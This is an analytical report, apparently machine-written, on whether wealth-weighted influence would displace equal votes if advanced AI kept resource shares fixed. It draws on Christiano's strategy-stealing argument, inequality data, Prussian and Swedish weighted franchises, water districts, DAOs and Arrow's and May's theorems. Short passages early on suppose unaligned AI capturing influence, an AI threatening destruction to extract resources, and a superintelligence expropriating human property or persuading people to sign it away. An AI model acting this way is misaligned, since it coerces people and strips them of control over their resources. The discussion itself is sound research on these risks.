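# Property-Weighted and Equal Political Influence When AI Preserves Resource Shares

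## Keeping resource shares fixed through the arrival of advanced AI

Most democracies distribute influence in two ways. In markets, influence is property-weighted, meaning proportional to a person's resources, so someone with twice the money can bid for twice as much land, labour or advertising. In elections, influence is equal because each adult has one vote, regardless of wealth. Much of ordinary politics, from campaign finance to taxation, concerns where one rule should take priority over the other.

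Writers on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do nearly all the work that people do, have come to the same question through the worry that AGI could give lasting control of the world to very few people, or to no humans at all. A modest hope is that everyone at least keeps their current fraction of the world's resources, an outcome this report calls share preservation. If total resources grew enough, share preservation would make a poor person far richer in absolute terms, but it would leave the ratio between that person's resources and a billionaire's unchanged.

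### The strategy-stealing argument

This hope usually starts from an argument about people and AI, not about rich and poor. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) imagines a world in which people control 99 percent of resources and unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals are not the ones people want it to have, controls the other 1 percent. People could expect to end up with 99 percent of the influence over the long-run future if, for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence that future, a group of people of similar size has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of "flexible influence". Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later what to use it for. People need that flexibility because they do not yet know what they want in the long run, while an AI with one fixed goal can start pursuing it at once.

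Christiano took the underlying symmetry argument from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In Taylor's model, *n* players each choose an action, and the game divides a single prize among them. Player *i*'s share *s*ᵢ is never negative, and the shares add up to 1. The rules treat the players alike, so if two players swap actions, they also swap payoffs.

If one coalition contains 1 percent of the players and another contains the remaining 99 percent, the large coalition can split into 99 groups, each as big as the small coalition. Each group chooses its actions by the small coalition's method, including any random element in it. By symmetry, all 100 groups expect the same share of the prize. The shares add up to 1, so each group expects 1/100 and the large coalition expects 99/100. More generally, for any whole number *k* above 1, a coalition with at least (*k* −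 1)/*k* of the players can secure an expected share of at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the prize. The 99 groups do not have to coordinate with one another, which helps because a large coalition is probably easier to spy on than a small one.

The argument needs a reason to think that copying works in the real world, which is not a symmetric game with a fixed prize. Christiano supposes that the long-run outcome depends on which outcomes are possible and on how much weight different preferences carry. People can do little to change which outcomes are possible, short of causing extinction, so most of their decisions affect the weights. Control of resources is one of the main sources of that weight today, and gathering resources looks easy to copy, since an aligned AI can do the same things as an unaligned AI and put the money in a different bank account.

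Christiano then lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. The most important is that people may not manage to build AI that pursues their goals, in which case only the other side can use the strategy of building a very capable AI. Threats could also break the assumption. A faction with 1 percent of the world's resources might threaten to destroy everything unless it gets half, and people who want to go on living cannot copy that. Shares of influence can also change when the two sides spend differently. If an AI with 1 percent of the resources puts everything it has into the long-run future and people put in only a tenth, the AI ends up with close to 10 percent of the influence.

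Christiano concludes that the assumption "isn't really true" but is a good enough approximation to act on. Besides copying a minority's strategy, a majority can tax savers or stop the minority from doing something bad. In the comments, Wei Dai is less sure, arguing that an AI that defers to its user will also respect the user's mistakes, and so may lose to an AI that plans for itself. Rohin Shah accepts that people who start with 99 percent of resources would probably keep that share, but wonders how they would get it. Shah worries most about futures in which unaligned AI gets the majority of resources.

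### Whose share stays the same

The discussion so far concerns humanity's share relative to AI's. Neither Christiano nor Taylor specifies how the 99 percent is divided among people, and the symmetry argument holds whether the 99 groups are equal slices of humankind or very rich families. So "people keep their share" can mean several different things.

Keeping resource shares fixed might mean keeping the human total, so that people together still hold their 99 percent. That total could be divided equally among people or held entirely by one government, company or dictator. Fixed shares might instead mean national shares, with each country keeping its present fraction of the world's resources and dividing it internally as it likes, including by vote. Or they might mean personal shares, so that someone who owns a billionth of the world's wealth before AGI owns a billionth of it afterwards. An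 individual's influence follows that individual's wealth only if personal shares are kept.

Taylor's own results count against extending the argument about humans' total share of resources to individual people's shares. If each player in the game stands for an equal unit of wealth and AI is left out, any group of owners is a coalition. Taylor proves that in some symmetric games a coalition with more than half the players can take almost everything. The proof uses a guessing game in which every player names a number from 1 to *k*, and the prize goes to those who named the most popular one. The majority picks a number at random and all its members name it. An outsider has a one in *k* chance of guessing that number, so when *k* is large, outsiders get almost nothing.

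A single person is always an outsider in this sense. Christiano makes the related point that a majority can copy a minority's strategy when it depends on finding allies, but not the other way around. Even a majority's guarantee goes up in steps. A reader of Taylor's post pointed out games in which coalitions of nearly two-thirds can get no more than half. So if personal shares do last through the arrival of AGI, something other than symmetry would have to protect them, such as a legal system that still works or instructions that the AIs follow.

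### How unequal the shares are

Personal share preservation would keep wealth divided roughly as it is now. According to *Global Economic Inequality* (2026), a chapter of the World Inequality Lab's *World Inequality Report 2026*, the richest 10 percent of adults own three-quarters of the world's wealth, the richest 1 percent own 37 percent, and the poorer half own 2 percent.

The Gini coefficient measures wealth inequality on a scale from 0, if everyone owns the same amount, to 1, if one person owns everything. The World Inequality Lab's wealth shares imply a world Gini above 0.79, which is what it would be if everyone within each group were equally rich. The Lab puts average wealth at about $6,500 per adult in the poorer half and $53 billion among the 56 richest adults. If influence were proportional to wealth, an average member of the richest 56 would have as much influence as eight million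 average members of the poorer half.

On these figures, the richest tenth, with three-quarters of the units of wealth, are a majority coalition in Taylor's sense. In a symmetric game they could be sure of three-quarters of the prize, and in some games they could take nearly all of it. The poorer half of humanity, with 2 percent of the wealth, would not be guaranteed any of the prize.

Other estimates show a similar concentration of wealth but differ in detail, which is not surprising when many countries publish little about who owns what. The *G20 Global Inequality Report* (2025), by the G20 Extraordinary Committee of Independent Experts on Global Inequality, puts the top 1 percent's share higher, at 42.3 percent in 2023, and the bottom half's at only 0.8 percent. UBS's *Global Wealth Report 2026* (2026) covers 56 markets with an estimated 92 percent of the world's wealth. In that sample,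 the 1.5 percent of adults with more than a million dollars hold 48.4 percent of the total, while the roughly two-fifths with less than $10,000 hold 0.6 percent.

National shares are unequal as well, though less so. In UBS's sample, 35.7 percent of personal wealth is in the United States, where about 7 percent of the adults live, and 18.5 percent is in Greater China. UNU-WIDER's working paper *Comparing global inequality of income and wealth*, which uses data meant to represent every country, attributes around half of world wealth inequality, measured by the Gini coefficient, to differences between countries. Freezing national shares and dividing each country's wealth equally among its citizens would therefore preserve roughly half of today's inequality.

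The rest of the wealth inequality is within countries, and it varies widely. UBS reports a wealth Gini of 0.77 for the United States, 0.60 for mainland China, 0.59 for the United Kingdom and 0.38 for Slovakia. Sweden, despite its reputation for equality, has a Gini of 0.74. These figures cover only personal wealth, so they exclude government assets, over which voters have at least some control.

### Influence that does not come from property

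Wealth figures understate how much most people count today, because most people have something besides property, most clearly the ability to work. According to the World Inequality Lab, the poorer half of the world owns 2 percent of the wealth but receives 8 percent of the income, while the richest tenth own three-quarters of the wealth and receive 53 percent of the income. If AGI did nearly all the work and wages dwindled, income would come mostly from assets, and each group's share of income would move towards its share of wealth. The poorer half could lose most of its share of world income even if everyone's share of property stayed the same, because preserving property shares does not preserve what people can earn.

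Work gives people influence as well as income, because employers and governments have to bargain with people whose labour they need. AGI directly threatens that bargaining power. Military service also gives citizens influence, because a government that relies on them to fight has reason to keep them willing, and because soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Autonomous weapons would weaken both checks.

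AI's effect on people's ability to organise is harder to predict. Unions, parties, churches and protest movements let people with little money act together, and AI could help such groups plan, write and recruit at almost no cost. It could equally help a government or an employer monitor them.

Losing a job to AI does not take away a person's right to vote. But elections bind officials partly because the public can make trouble for those who ignore the result, including by striking or refusing to serve. Money also already affects elections. The World Inequality Lab's *Executive Summary* (2026) to the same report notes that in France and South Korea the richest 10 percent of citizens provide most political donations, and that working-class voters in Western democracies have scattered across parties or lack strong representation.

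Property is the only source of influence on this list that AGI would probably strengthen, because owners could use it to hire machine labour in any quantity. Even if everyone's share of property stayed fixed, people whose influence rests mainly on their work would therefore lose influence relative to people whose influence rests on assets.

### Whether property would survive at all

Many people who write about AI doubt that existing property rights would survive the arrival of advanced AI. In *On Owning Galaxies* (2026), Simon Lermen criticises those who expect to trade their shares in AI companies for moons and galaxies. Lermen argues that property rights are entries in government databases and hold only while some state or organisation has the force to back them. The Aztecs' wealth did not stop the Spanish from taking their gold by force. An AI much more powerful than any state would have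 no more reason to respect human property claims than the Spanish had to respect the Aztecs', and even an AI that followed the letter of the law could persuade people to sign their property away.

Lermen also argues that even an AI that had humanity's interests at heart would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it arrived.

The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Lermen had tentatively counted among the believers, replied in the comments. Alexander agreed that if AI is misaligned nobody gets anything, and defended the survival of property only as one of many possible scenarios. They disagree about what aligned AI would be like. Alexander thinks AI devoted to the moral good is very hard to build and not what companies are working on. If things go well, he thinks AI is more likely to follow its specification, the document in which a company sets out how its models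 should behave. That document will probably keep telling models to serve users, obey national law and defer to a corporate board. He expects that policy-makers would then take advice from such systems, and that the old order would gradually develop into the new one, partly because rich people want to keep it and partly because nobody would have time to replace it.

Other commenters doubted that rules written for chatbots would hold for a superintelligence or stop a determined chief executive from bending them. Alexander had cited a branch of *AI 2027*, a scenario he helped write, and another commenter read that branch as ending with an Oversight Committee in charge and shareholders of no importance. Alexander answered that wealth still exists in that ending. Both could be right, since owners might keep fortunes that buy almost anything except a say over the AIs, and their property would then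 give them no political influence.

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that even self-interested AIs would have a reason to leave human property alone if they owned property themselves. They would have a stake in the legal system, and any that joined in one expropriation would have to fear being the next victim. One counterargument, in Lermen's essay, is that AIs might recognise one another's property but not people's. Whether they could do so safely depends partly on whether today's AIs expect stronger successors, which might exclude them too. In the AXRP podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi argues that even AIs with no fear of becoming obsolete may not end human property rights.

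Governments can also change resource shares without help from AI. *Dos Capital*, a critique of a forecast in which private property lasts into the age of superintelligence, points out that the forecast comes with a call for aggressive wealth taxes.

None of these arguments is strong enough to support a confident prediction either way. The following sections discuss what would happen to government by equals if each person's share of the world's resources did stay fixed.

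## Voting weighted by property: what it is and how it has worked

Influence can be proportional to wealth in two ways. Owners might each decide how to use their own fraction of the world's resources, or they might cast votes in proportion to their wealth on a question that binds everybody. Preserving shares by itself gives owners only the first kind of influence, since they could keep their property under any voting rule, or with no voting at all.

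Majority rule and letting each voter direct a share of the money differ most when one side has slightly more than half the votes. In *Ideal governance (for companies, countries and more)*, Holden Karnofsky imagines the US Congress deciding how to spend $1 trillion. Under majority rule, a coalition with 51 percent of the votes controls all of it. If each member directed an equal slice instead, that coalition would control $510 billion and the remaining members would control $490 billion.

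A decision to ban something or go to war is harder to divide. Karnofsky describes one proposal to settle such questions by weighted lottery, so that a bill with 70 percent support has a 70 percent chance of passing. Members would bargain before the draw, and even a small minority would have something to trade, which ordinary weighted voting does not guarantee.

Owners can also use their votes to redistribute property. If they vote by wealth on how to divide the world's resources, a bloc with 51 percent of the wealth can vote itself everything, much as a majority coalition can in some of Taylor's games. Weighting votes by property therefore does not guarantee that property shares will last. To guarantee that, a constitution would have to bar votes on some kinds of redistribution.

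### How much power a vote carries

Even when nobody has a majority, a voter's power can be very different from their share of the votes. The Banzhaf power index measures how often a voter could change the result. A voter is critical to a group of yes voters if the group wins with that voter and would lose without them. If voter *i* is critical to *b*ᵢ of the possible groups, the voter's index is *b*ᵢ divided by the total of these counts for all voters, so the indices add up to 1.

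Suppose A has 50 votes, B has 49 and C has 1, and a proposal needs 51 to pass. Only three groups can win.

| Voting yes | Votes | Critical voters |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 99 | A and B |
| A and C | 51 | A and C |
| A, B and C | 100 | A |

A is critical three times, and B and C once each, so their indices are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. C has as much power with one vote as B has with 49, because A needs one partner and either will do. If B gave one vote to A, A would have 51 votes and an index of 1, and B and C would have no power.

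The same arithmetic can be applied to world wealth if each group in the World Inequality Lab's figures votes as a bloc, with votes in proportion to wealth, and a simple majority wins. The richest 1 percent of adults have 37 percent of the votes, the next 9 percent have 38 percent, the next 40 percent have 23 percent, and the poorer half have 2 percent. Any two of the three richer groups can pass a proposal, and the poorer half can never change the outcome, so the index is 1/3 for each of the richer groups and zero for the poorer half. If each group directed its own property instead, the poorer half would at least control its 2 percent.

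The index treats every combination of yes and no votes as equally likely, so it reflects the voting rules but not the fact that some voters nearly always side together, some never do, and many don't vote.

### Prussia's three classes

Prussia elected the lower house of its parliament by a tax-weighted system, the three-class franchise, from the mid-nineteenth century until 1918. Officials ranked the male taxpayers of each municipality by the direct taxes they paid. The highest taxpayers, who together paid a third of the tax, formed the first class. Those who paid the next third formed the second class, and everyone else formed the third. Each class in a ward chose the same number of delegates, and the delegates elected the deputies.

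Becker and Hornung, in *The Political Economy of the Prussian Three-class Franchise* (2020), report that the first class contained fewer than 5 percent of voters on average, the second roughly an eighth, and the third more than four-fifths. A first-class voter had about 17.5 times as many votes as a third-class voter. If each class's delegates voted together, any two classes could defeat the other, so the two upper classes together could outvote more than four-fifths of the electorate.

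Some local results were more extreme. In one Pomeranian ward, two men made up the first class, another two the second, and 160 the third. In Essen's city elections, which also used three classes, the steelmaker Krupp was at times the only voter in the first class and chose a third of the council alone. The dividing lines could also be arbitrary. In a Rhineland ward in 1861, three men each paid 270 thalers in tax, but two were placed in the first class and the other in the second, with ten people who paid less.

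Historians have generally thought that this system served the Junkers, the landed nobility. Becker and Hornung tested that view on 329 recorded votes in the lower house between 1867 and 1903. They placed deputies on a scale from liberal to conservative according to who voted with whom, and compared these positions with how unequal voting power was in each deputy's constituency.

Deputies from constituencies with more unequal votes were more liberal. A deputy from a constituency at the 90th percentile of vote inequality was about 20 percent closer to the liberal extreme than one from a constituency at the 10th percentile. Unequal landownership was associated with conservative voting, as historians had expected. The link between unequal votes and liberal deputies was strongest where large firms were common. Becker and Hornung's explanation is that fast-growing incomes let industrialists crowd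 landowners out of the upper classes and then use their votes for policies that suited business.

Liberal policy in this period included free primary schools and more local control over administration, but also private railways and tax relief on dividends. It included little redistribution. The Social Democrats held seats from 1871 in the Reichstag, the national parliament, which men elected by equal votes, but won none in the Prussian house until 1908. Becker and Hornung's comparison is good evidence about which wealthy people gained from the three-class system, but because every constituency in their data used that system, it cannot show whom Prussians would have elected with equal votes.

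The system was also hard to reform, because reform needed the votes of deputies elected under it. Becker and Hornung cite Daniel Ziblatt's finding that in a failed attempt to abolish it in 1912, deputies from areas with concentrated landownership were more likely to vote to keep it. According to a VoxEU column, by the eve of the First World War Prussia was the last major industrial country where voting was at once unequal, public and indirect.

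### Swedish municipalities with one majority voter

Sweden's rural municipalities tied votes to wealth more closely than Prussia did. Between 1862 and 1909 they gave taxpayers, including companies, votes in proportion to taxable income, with no upper limit for most of that time. An official investigation of 1871, cited in Uppenberg and Olsson's *Under the Landlord's Thumb* (2021), found that a single voter held a majority in 54 municipalities and at least a quarter of the votes in another 300.

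Most people had no vote. *The causal effect of political power on the provision of public education* (Lindgren, Pettersson-Lidbom and Tyrefors, 2021) describes a typical municipality of 1,540 people in 1871, of whom 156 could vote. In 1900, one industrial firm had 87,974 votes in its municipality, when the average taxpayer had about 50.

School spending is a good test of who was in charge, because municipalities set their own income tax and spent more on primary education than on anything else. Landowners relied on child labour and had little interest in paying for schools, while industrialists wanted educated workers. Lindgren and colleagues followed 2,193 municipalities from 1881 to 1909. They found that school spending barely changed as the non-farm share of votes grew, until that share passed half, after which spending rose with it. Where non-farm interests held all the votes, spending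 was 90 to 120 percent higher within about four years than where landowners had a majority.

Lindgren and colleagues also estimated the turning point from the data and found it was between 47 and 52 percent. So industrialists with 45 percent of the votes got far less than 45 percent of the school budget they wanted.

Spending kept rising above 50 percent, even though a bare majority should have been enough, probably because attendance was low. Often fewer than ten people came to the meetings where these decisions were made, so a bloc with 51 percent of the registered votes could easily be outvoted, while a bloc with 90 percent rarely would be.

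As in Prussia, weighted votes helped industrialists prevail over landowners. Parliament had not planned this when it agreed unanimously in 1863 to make votes proportional to taxable income. Companies were few and small at the time. Non-farm interests had a majority in 206 municipalities in 1872 and in 781 by 1909.

Andersson and Berger (2016), in *Elites and the Expansion of Education in 19th-century Sweden*, compared 1,150 rural municipalities in the early 1870s, before most of Sweden's industrial growth. Municipalities where one voter held at least a tenth of the votes spent more on primary schools than the others. Spending was typically lower where more of the population could vote, perhaps because small farmers did not want to pay the tax.

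Lindgren and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about landowners, and object that Andersson and Berger rely on data from a single year. Andersson and Berger tried to rule out other explanations by matching similar municipalities and by using the land's suitability for farming to predict where landed elites would be. But data that follow the same places for decades are better evidence of what happens when voting power shifts. Neither study supports the view that concentrated votes always kept children out of school.

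The official vote counts probably understate the power of large landowners. The 1862 law gave tenants the votes that came with the land they rented, partly to stop their landlords from gaining majorities. Uppenberg and Olsson found leases in southern Sweden in which landlords kept those votes for themselves, although the King in Council repeatedly ruled this illegal. Lars Trulsson, a farmhand, signed a lease with such a clause in 1860 and another in 1878, and the landlord did not revise the clause until 1888. Members of parliament repeatedly proposed limiting the number of votes one person could hold, and in 1900 they passed a mild limit that affected 42 municipalities.

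The industrialists gained voting power in both countries because their incomes grew faster than landowners' incomes. If everyone's share of resources stayed fixed, no new group could gain power this way. A wealth-weighted electorate would keep its original balance of interests unless the owners changed their minds or their heirs wanted something different.

### Landowner votes in American water districts

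Democracies have mostly abandoned property-weighted votes for general government, but American law still allows them in some special-purpose districts. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Salyer Land Co. et al. v. Tulare Lake Basin Water Storage District* (1973). The district stored and distributed water for 193,000 acres of California farmland, where 77 people lived. Only landowners could vote for its board, with one vote for every $100 of assessed land value.

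The Court upheld this rule by six votes to three. Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the majority, stressed that the district had a narrow purpose. It ran no schools or police, and it charged the costs of its projects to the land that benefited. The opinions in *Salyer Land Co. v. Tulare Water District* (1973), published by the Environmental Law Reporter, describe one project for which the J.G. Boswell Company had 37,825 votes and a bill of $817,685, while three small landowners had one vote each and owed $46 between them.

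Small owners also had some protection, because a project needed a majority of voters as well as a majority of votes. About 190 owners made up a majority of voters, and the smallest 190 owned 2.34 percent of the land.

In dissent, Justice William Douglas argued that the district's decisions could ruin people who owned no land. During a flood in 1969, the board voted 6–4 to shelve a plan to divert water into another lake basin, where Boswell was leasing farmland. Water covered 88,000 acres of the district and, at its highest, stood more than 15 feet above the home of a resident who had no vote. The double majority did not help that resident, because it applied to new projects and counted only landowners.

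Boswell owned just under a third of the district's land, yet Douglas wrote that it had enough votes to choose most of the board. Each director represented a separate division, so an owner could win a majority of the board by dominating enough divisions. Douglas also wrote that the district had held no election since 1947.

Rehnquist and Douglas counted different burdens. Votes in the Tulare district matched burdens almost exactly if the only burden was paying to build canals, but not if flooding also counted.

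In *Ball v. James* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same exception to a body that affects far more people. It narrowly upheld landowner voting in an Arizona district that sold electricity to almost half the state's population. That utility, the Salt River Project, still fills most of its board seats through votes weighted by acreage. The Arizona Capitol Times estimates that around 40,000 of the utility's 2 million customers can vote.

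Acreage voting has not always favoured business there. Axios' *Clean energy team prevails in SRP board election* (2026) reports that the winning slate was backed by a labour group and the actress Jane Fonda's climate committee. Turnout rose from about 7,500 ballots in 2024 to about 36,000, a figure that probably counts many owners twice because the project elects two boards. The business-backed side kept its majority on the board that oversees water delivery.

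### Token votes in blockchain organisations

The newest examples of property-weighted voting are decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs. A DAO manages software that runs on a blockchain, and often a large treasury. Its members vote with tokens that anyone can buy, and members with more tokens usually have more votes.

*On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) studied 48 active DAOs with large treasuries and found that the ten largest holders had more than half of the voting power in 39 of them. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) examines participation and reports that voters who each cast more than 5 percent of the votes on a proposal together control 76.2 percent of the voting power.

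Ownership is extremely unequal too. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) reports Gini coefficients above 0.99 for token holdings in four well-known DAOs. That is higher than most estimates for world wealth, but the comparison is rough because researchers can see only addresses, not the people behind them. One person may use many addresses, and an exchange may hold thousands of customers' tokens at a single address.

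The choice of measure makes a large difference. *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts* (2026) points out that the two addresses with the most tokens in Uniswap, a DAO that runs a trading system, cannot vote. One belongs to the DAO's own governance software, and the other is where people send tokens to destroy them. For voting, the paper favors the Nakamoto coefficient, the smallest number of holders who could together reach a decision threshold. This is closer to Banzhaf's approach because it depends on who can change a result, not on how evenly tokens are spread. It can still miss some kinds of control. *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (2025) describes how a few people can dominate a DAO whose tokens look widely spread, for instance when most holders never vote.

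Pahari and colleagues trace much of the concentration to rules with sensible purposes. Thirty-six of the DAOs require holders to register before voting, and on average only 21 percent of the eligible tokens in those DAOs are registered. Fifteen also require voters to lock up their tokens for a time. This deters raiders, who have sometimes bought many tokens, voted to give themselves the treasury, and then sold the tokens.

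But many holders do not want to lock up their money for as long as four years. To stay free to sell, a large share of owners have handed their tokens to intermediaries, which pass on most of the profits and keep the votes. One intermediary has 53 percent of the voting power in a DAO called Curve, and another has 65 percent in one called Balancer.

### Why companies give each share a vote

Companies also weight votes by property. The usual rule is one vote per share, so a person with a thousand shares has a thousand votes. (Some companies, including some AI developers, give certain shares more votes than others.)

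The main argument for one share, one vote is that shareholders have the most reason to care whether a decision makes the company more or less valuable. Workers, lenders and suppliers are owed what is in their contracts, while shareholders get whatever is left after everyone else has been paid. The shareholders with the most shares therefore have the most at stake.

Keeping votes in line with shares also discourages self-dealing. Suppose someone with 51 percent of the votes can push through a deal that costs the company $100 million but pays them $20 million privately. If they also own 51 percent of the shares, their part of the loss is $51 million, and they will turn the deal down. If they own only 10 percent of the shares, their part is $10 million, and they profit from the deal. A private payment of $60 million would tempt even the 51 percent owner, so company law adds other protections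 for minority shareholders.

Shareholders also want similar things. They may disagree about politics or religion, but nearly all of them are better off if the company is worth more, so being outvoted usually does them little harm. Those who dislike how the company is run can sell their shares. A critic who thinks they could run it better can buy enough shares to take over, and will lose money if they are wrong.

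These conditions describe a state poorly. The Swedish parliament used something like the shareholder argument in 1862, when it reasoned that everyone who paid local tax should have a say in local government. But residents had more at stake than their tax bills. When landowners kept school spending low, they saved money and other people's children went without an education. No contract limits how much a resident can lose from bad government, and people with no property can lose their freedom or their lives.

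Some companies also fail this test. Karnofsky says he has talked to the heads of several organisations who thought their work affected society too much for ordinary shareholder control, and gives an AI company as an example. If its product did great harm, most of the victims would not be shareholders.

Citizens' aims also differ more than those of shareholders, nearly all of whom want the share price to rise. Even the wealthy voters of Prussia and Sweden disagreed about railways, canals and schools, and people without votes had interests of their own.

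Leaving a country is also much harder than leaving a company. A shareholder can sell in minutes, but an emigrant may have to give up a job, a language and a circle of friends, and needs another country to let them in. Emigrants also can't sell their citizenship to someone who values it more. Landowners in the Tulare water district were closer to shareholders, since they could sell their land or petition to withdraw land that the district did not benefit, but residents who owned no land could only move away.

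## What votes and markets each add up

Few property owners today get extra votes for what they own. They influence the world mainly by buying, selling, hiring and building, and nobody counts their decisions or announces a result. Comparing that process with an election requires a framework that covers both.

### Voting and the market as social choice rules

In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), the economist Kenneth Arrow described voting and the market as the two main ways a capitalist democracy makes social choices. Both have to combine the wishes of many people who disagree, whereas under a dictator or a strict religious code, a single will decides everything.

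In Arrow's framework, people disagree about which "social state" is best. A social state is a complete description of what each person has, how much each person works, which resources go into each kind of production, and what the community does collectively, such as putting up statues. Each person ranks all possible social states, with ties allowed. A social choice rule turns these rankings into one ranking for society. Arrow required the social ranking to be as consistent as a sensible person's, so that if society prefers x to y and y to z, it also prefers x to z.

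People can rank social states by any standard. Arrow calls a ranking based only on a person's own consumption that person's tastes, and a ranking that includes their ideas of fairness their values. Voters can express their values, but a market responds only to tastes. Arrow admits that the line between the two is blurred, since a neighbour's tidy lawn can please someone almost as much as their own.

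### Majority cycles

Arrow uses an example with three voters and three foreign policies to show how the obvious way to build a social ranking, a majority vote on each pair of options, can fail.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disarmament | Cold war | Hot war |
| 2 | Cold war | Hot war | Disarmament |
| 3 | Hot war | Disarmament | Cold war |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer disarmament to cold war, and voters 1 and 2 prefer cold war to hot war. If the majority's preferences were consistent, a majority would also prefer disarmament to hot war, but voters 2 and 3 prefer hot war to disarmament. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, even though each voter's ranking is consistent.

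Whoever sets the order of the votes can then choose the winner. If the first vote is between disarmament and cold war, and the winner faces hot war, the result is hot war. Starting with cold war against hot war produces disarmament, and starting with hot war against disarmament produces cold war. Arrow thought that Congress had recently fallen into such a cycle over whether federal aid to education should go to no schools, to public schools only, or to both public and church schools.

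Votes on how to divide wealth are especially prone to cycles. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe are dividing 100 units by majority vote. Ana and Ben can take 50 each and leave Chloe nothing. Chloe can then offer Ana 60 and keep 40, which leaves Ben nothing. Ben can respond by offering Chloe 60 and keeping 40, which leaves Ana nothing. Ana can then propose going back to the first split, and Ben will agree because he gets 50 instead of 40.

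Some sets of preferences avoid this problem. Suppose the options lie along a line, such as levels of spending on a park, and each voter has a favourite level and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority rule then gives a consistent ranking if the number of voters is odd, with the middle voter's favourite at the top (Le Breton and Weymark, 2002, *Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains*). Voter 3 in Arrow's example does not fit this pattern, because that voter prefers both extremes to the policy between them. Ana, Ben and Chloe do not fit it either, because no single line can represent all the ways of dividing 100 units among three people who each want more.

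Weighting votes by wealth does not by itself prevent cycles. If the three voters in the table have 40, 35 and 25 percent of the votes, any two of them can still outvote the third, so the cycle remains. If one voter has 51 percent, the cycle disappears, but only because the social ranking is now the same as that voter's. Arrow calls someone a dictator if their preference between any two options always becomes society's preference. By this definition, each of the 54 Swedish municipalities where one taxpayer held a majority of the votes had a dictator, at least when that taxpayer attended the meeting.

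### Arrow's theorem

Arrow asked whether some cleverer rule could do better, and proved that none can if it has to meet a few conditions that look mild. In the modern version that Le Breton and Weymark give, there are four:

- The rule works whatever rankings people happen to have.
- If everyone prefers x to y, society prefers x to y.
- Society's ranking of x against y depends only on how each person ranks x against y. (This is the independence of irrelevant alternatives.)
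- Nobody is a dictator.

When there are at least three options, no rule that produces a consistent social ranking satisfies all four conditions.

Independence is the least obvious of the conditions. Arrow illustrates it with a points system often used in clubs, which gives 4 points for a first choice, 3 for a second, 2 for a third and 1 for a fourth. Two voters rank four candidates x, y, z, w, and a third voter ranks them z, w, x, y. Candidate x wins with 10 points, and z comes second with 8. If y drops out, x and z tie, even though all three voters preferred x to y. The independence condition requires that the choice between x and z not depend on y.

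The proof works by shrinking a decisive group. A group is decisive if, for any options x and y, society prefers x to y whenever all the group's members do. The group containing everyone is decisive by the second condition. Suppose a decisive group is split into two parts, and the first part ranks three options x, y, z, the second ranks them y, z, x, and everyone else ranks them z, x, y. These rankings form the same cycle as in the foreign-policy example, with groups in place of voters.

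Both parts prefer y to z, so society does too. If society ranks x at least as high as y, it must also prefer x to z, although only the first part does. If society instead prefers y to x, it sides with the second part against everyone else. Either way, one part prevails on some pair of options although everyone else disagrees. Using independence, one can show that a group that prevails like this on one pair is decisive on every pair. Repeating the argument shrinks the decisive group to one person, who is a dictator.

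Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only rankings. Arrow points out that his conditions rule out comparing how much different people gain or lose. A ranking can show that Ana prefers x to y, but not how much she would give up to get x.

### What weighting by property gives up

With only two options, no cycle can arise, and several reasonable rules are available. Kenneth May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, identified conditions that only majority rule satisfies. Hansen (2009), in *Kenneth O. May*, writes each voter's view as a number *D*ᵢ, which is 1 if the voter prefers x, −1 if the voter prefers y, and 0 if the voter is indifferent. A rule turns the list of views into a group result, which is also 1, −1 or 0, where 0 is a tie.

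May assumed the rule always gives exactly one of these results, and added three conditions. Anonymity means that the result stays the same if two voters swap views. Neutrality means that if every voter switches sides, the result switches too, so the rule does not favour either option. Positive responsiveness means that if x is winning or tied and one voter moves towards x, x wins outright. Simple majority is the only rule that meets all three conditions.

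Anonymity means that only the number of voters on each side can matter. If the sides are equal, switching everyone's view leaves the numbers unchanged, so neutrality requires a tie. Positive responsiveness means that one extra vote for x breaks the tie in favour of x, and further votes keep x ahead.

Under a property-weighted vote, the result depends on whether *w*₁*D*₁ + *w*₂*D*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*D*ₙ is positive, negative or zero, where *w*ᵢ is voter *i*'s wealth. This rule always gives one result. It is neutral, because reversing every view reverses the sign of the total. It is also positively responsive as long as everyone owns something, because any movement towards x raises the total. It fails only one of May's conditions, anonymity.

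Suppose votes are weighted by wealth, and three people own 60, 25 and 15 percent of it. The largest owner wants y and the other two want x, so y wins by 60 to 40. If the largest and smallest owners swap views, two people still want x and one wants y, but x now wins by 85 to 15. The number of people who hold each view is no longer enough to determine the result.

Property weighting still treats people with the same wealth equally. If two people swapped both their fortunes and their views, the result would not change, so the rule does not favour anyone by name. In effect, it gives every dollar the same weight, whereas majority rule gives every person the same weight. A campaigner under equal votes gains as much from persuading one undecided person as another, but under property weighting the campaigner should start with the rich because their views carry more weight.

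Anonymity is a stronger condition than Arrow's requirement that there be no dictator. A weighted vote in which nobody has a majority can meet Arrow's requirement and still treat people very unequally. May's theorem shows that someone who defends property-weighted votes on a yes-or-no question has to argue against anonymity in particular, though it does not prove that anonymity is worth having.

### Buchanan's comparison

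The economist James Buchanan (1954) compared an idealised direct democracy with an idealised competitive market in *Vote et marché*, the French translation of his article "Individual Choice in Voting and the Market". He found six differences, of which only the last concerns wealth. People sometimes describe a market as an election in which each dollar is a vote, but Buchanan thought this analogy obscured more than it explained.

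The first difference is certainty. Shoppers get what they choose, but voters cannot know what they will get, even if they understand every policy perfectly, because the result depends on other people's votes. So a voter may have good reason not to vote for their favourite option, while a shopper with a fixed budget takes the bundle they like best.

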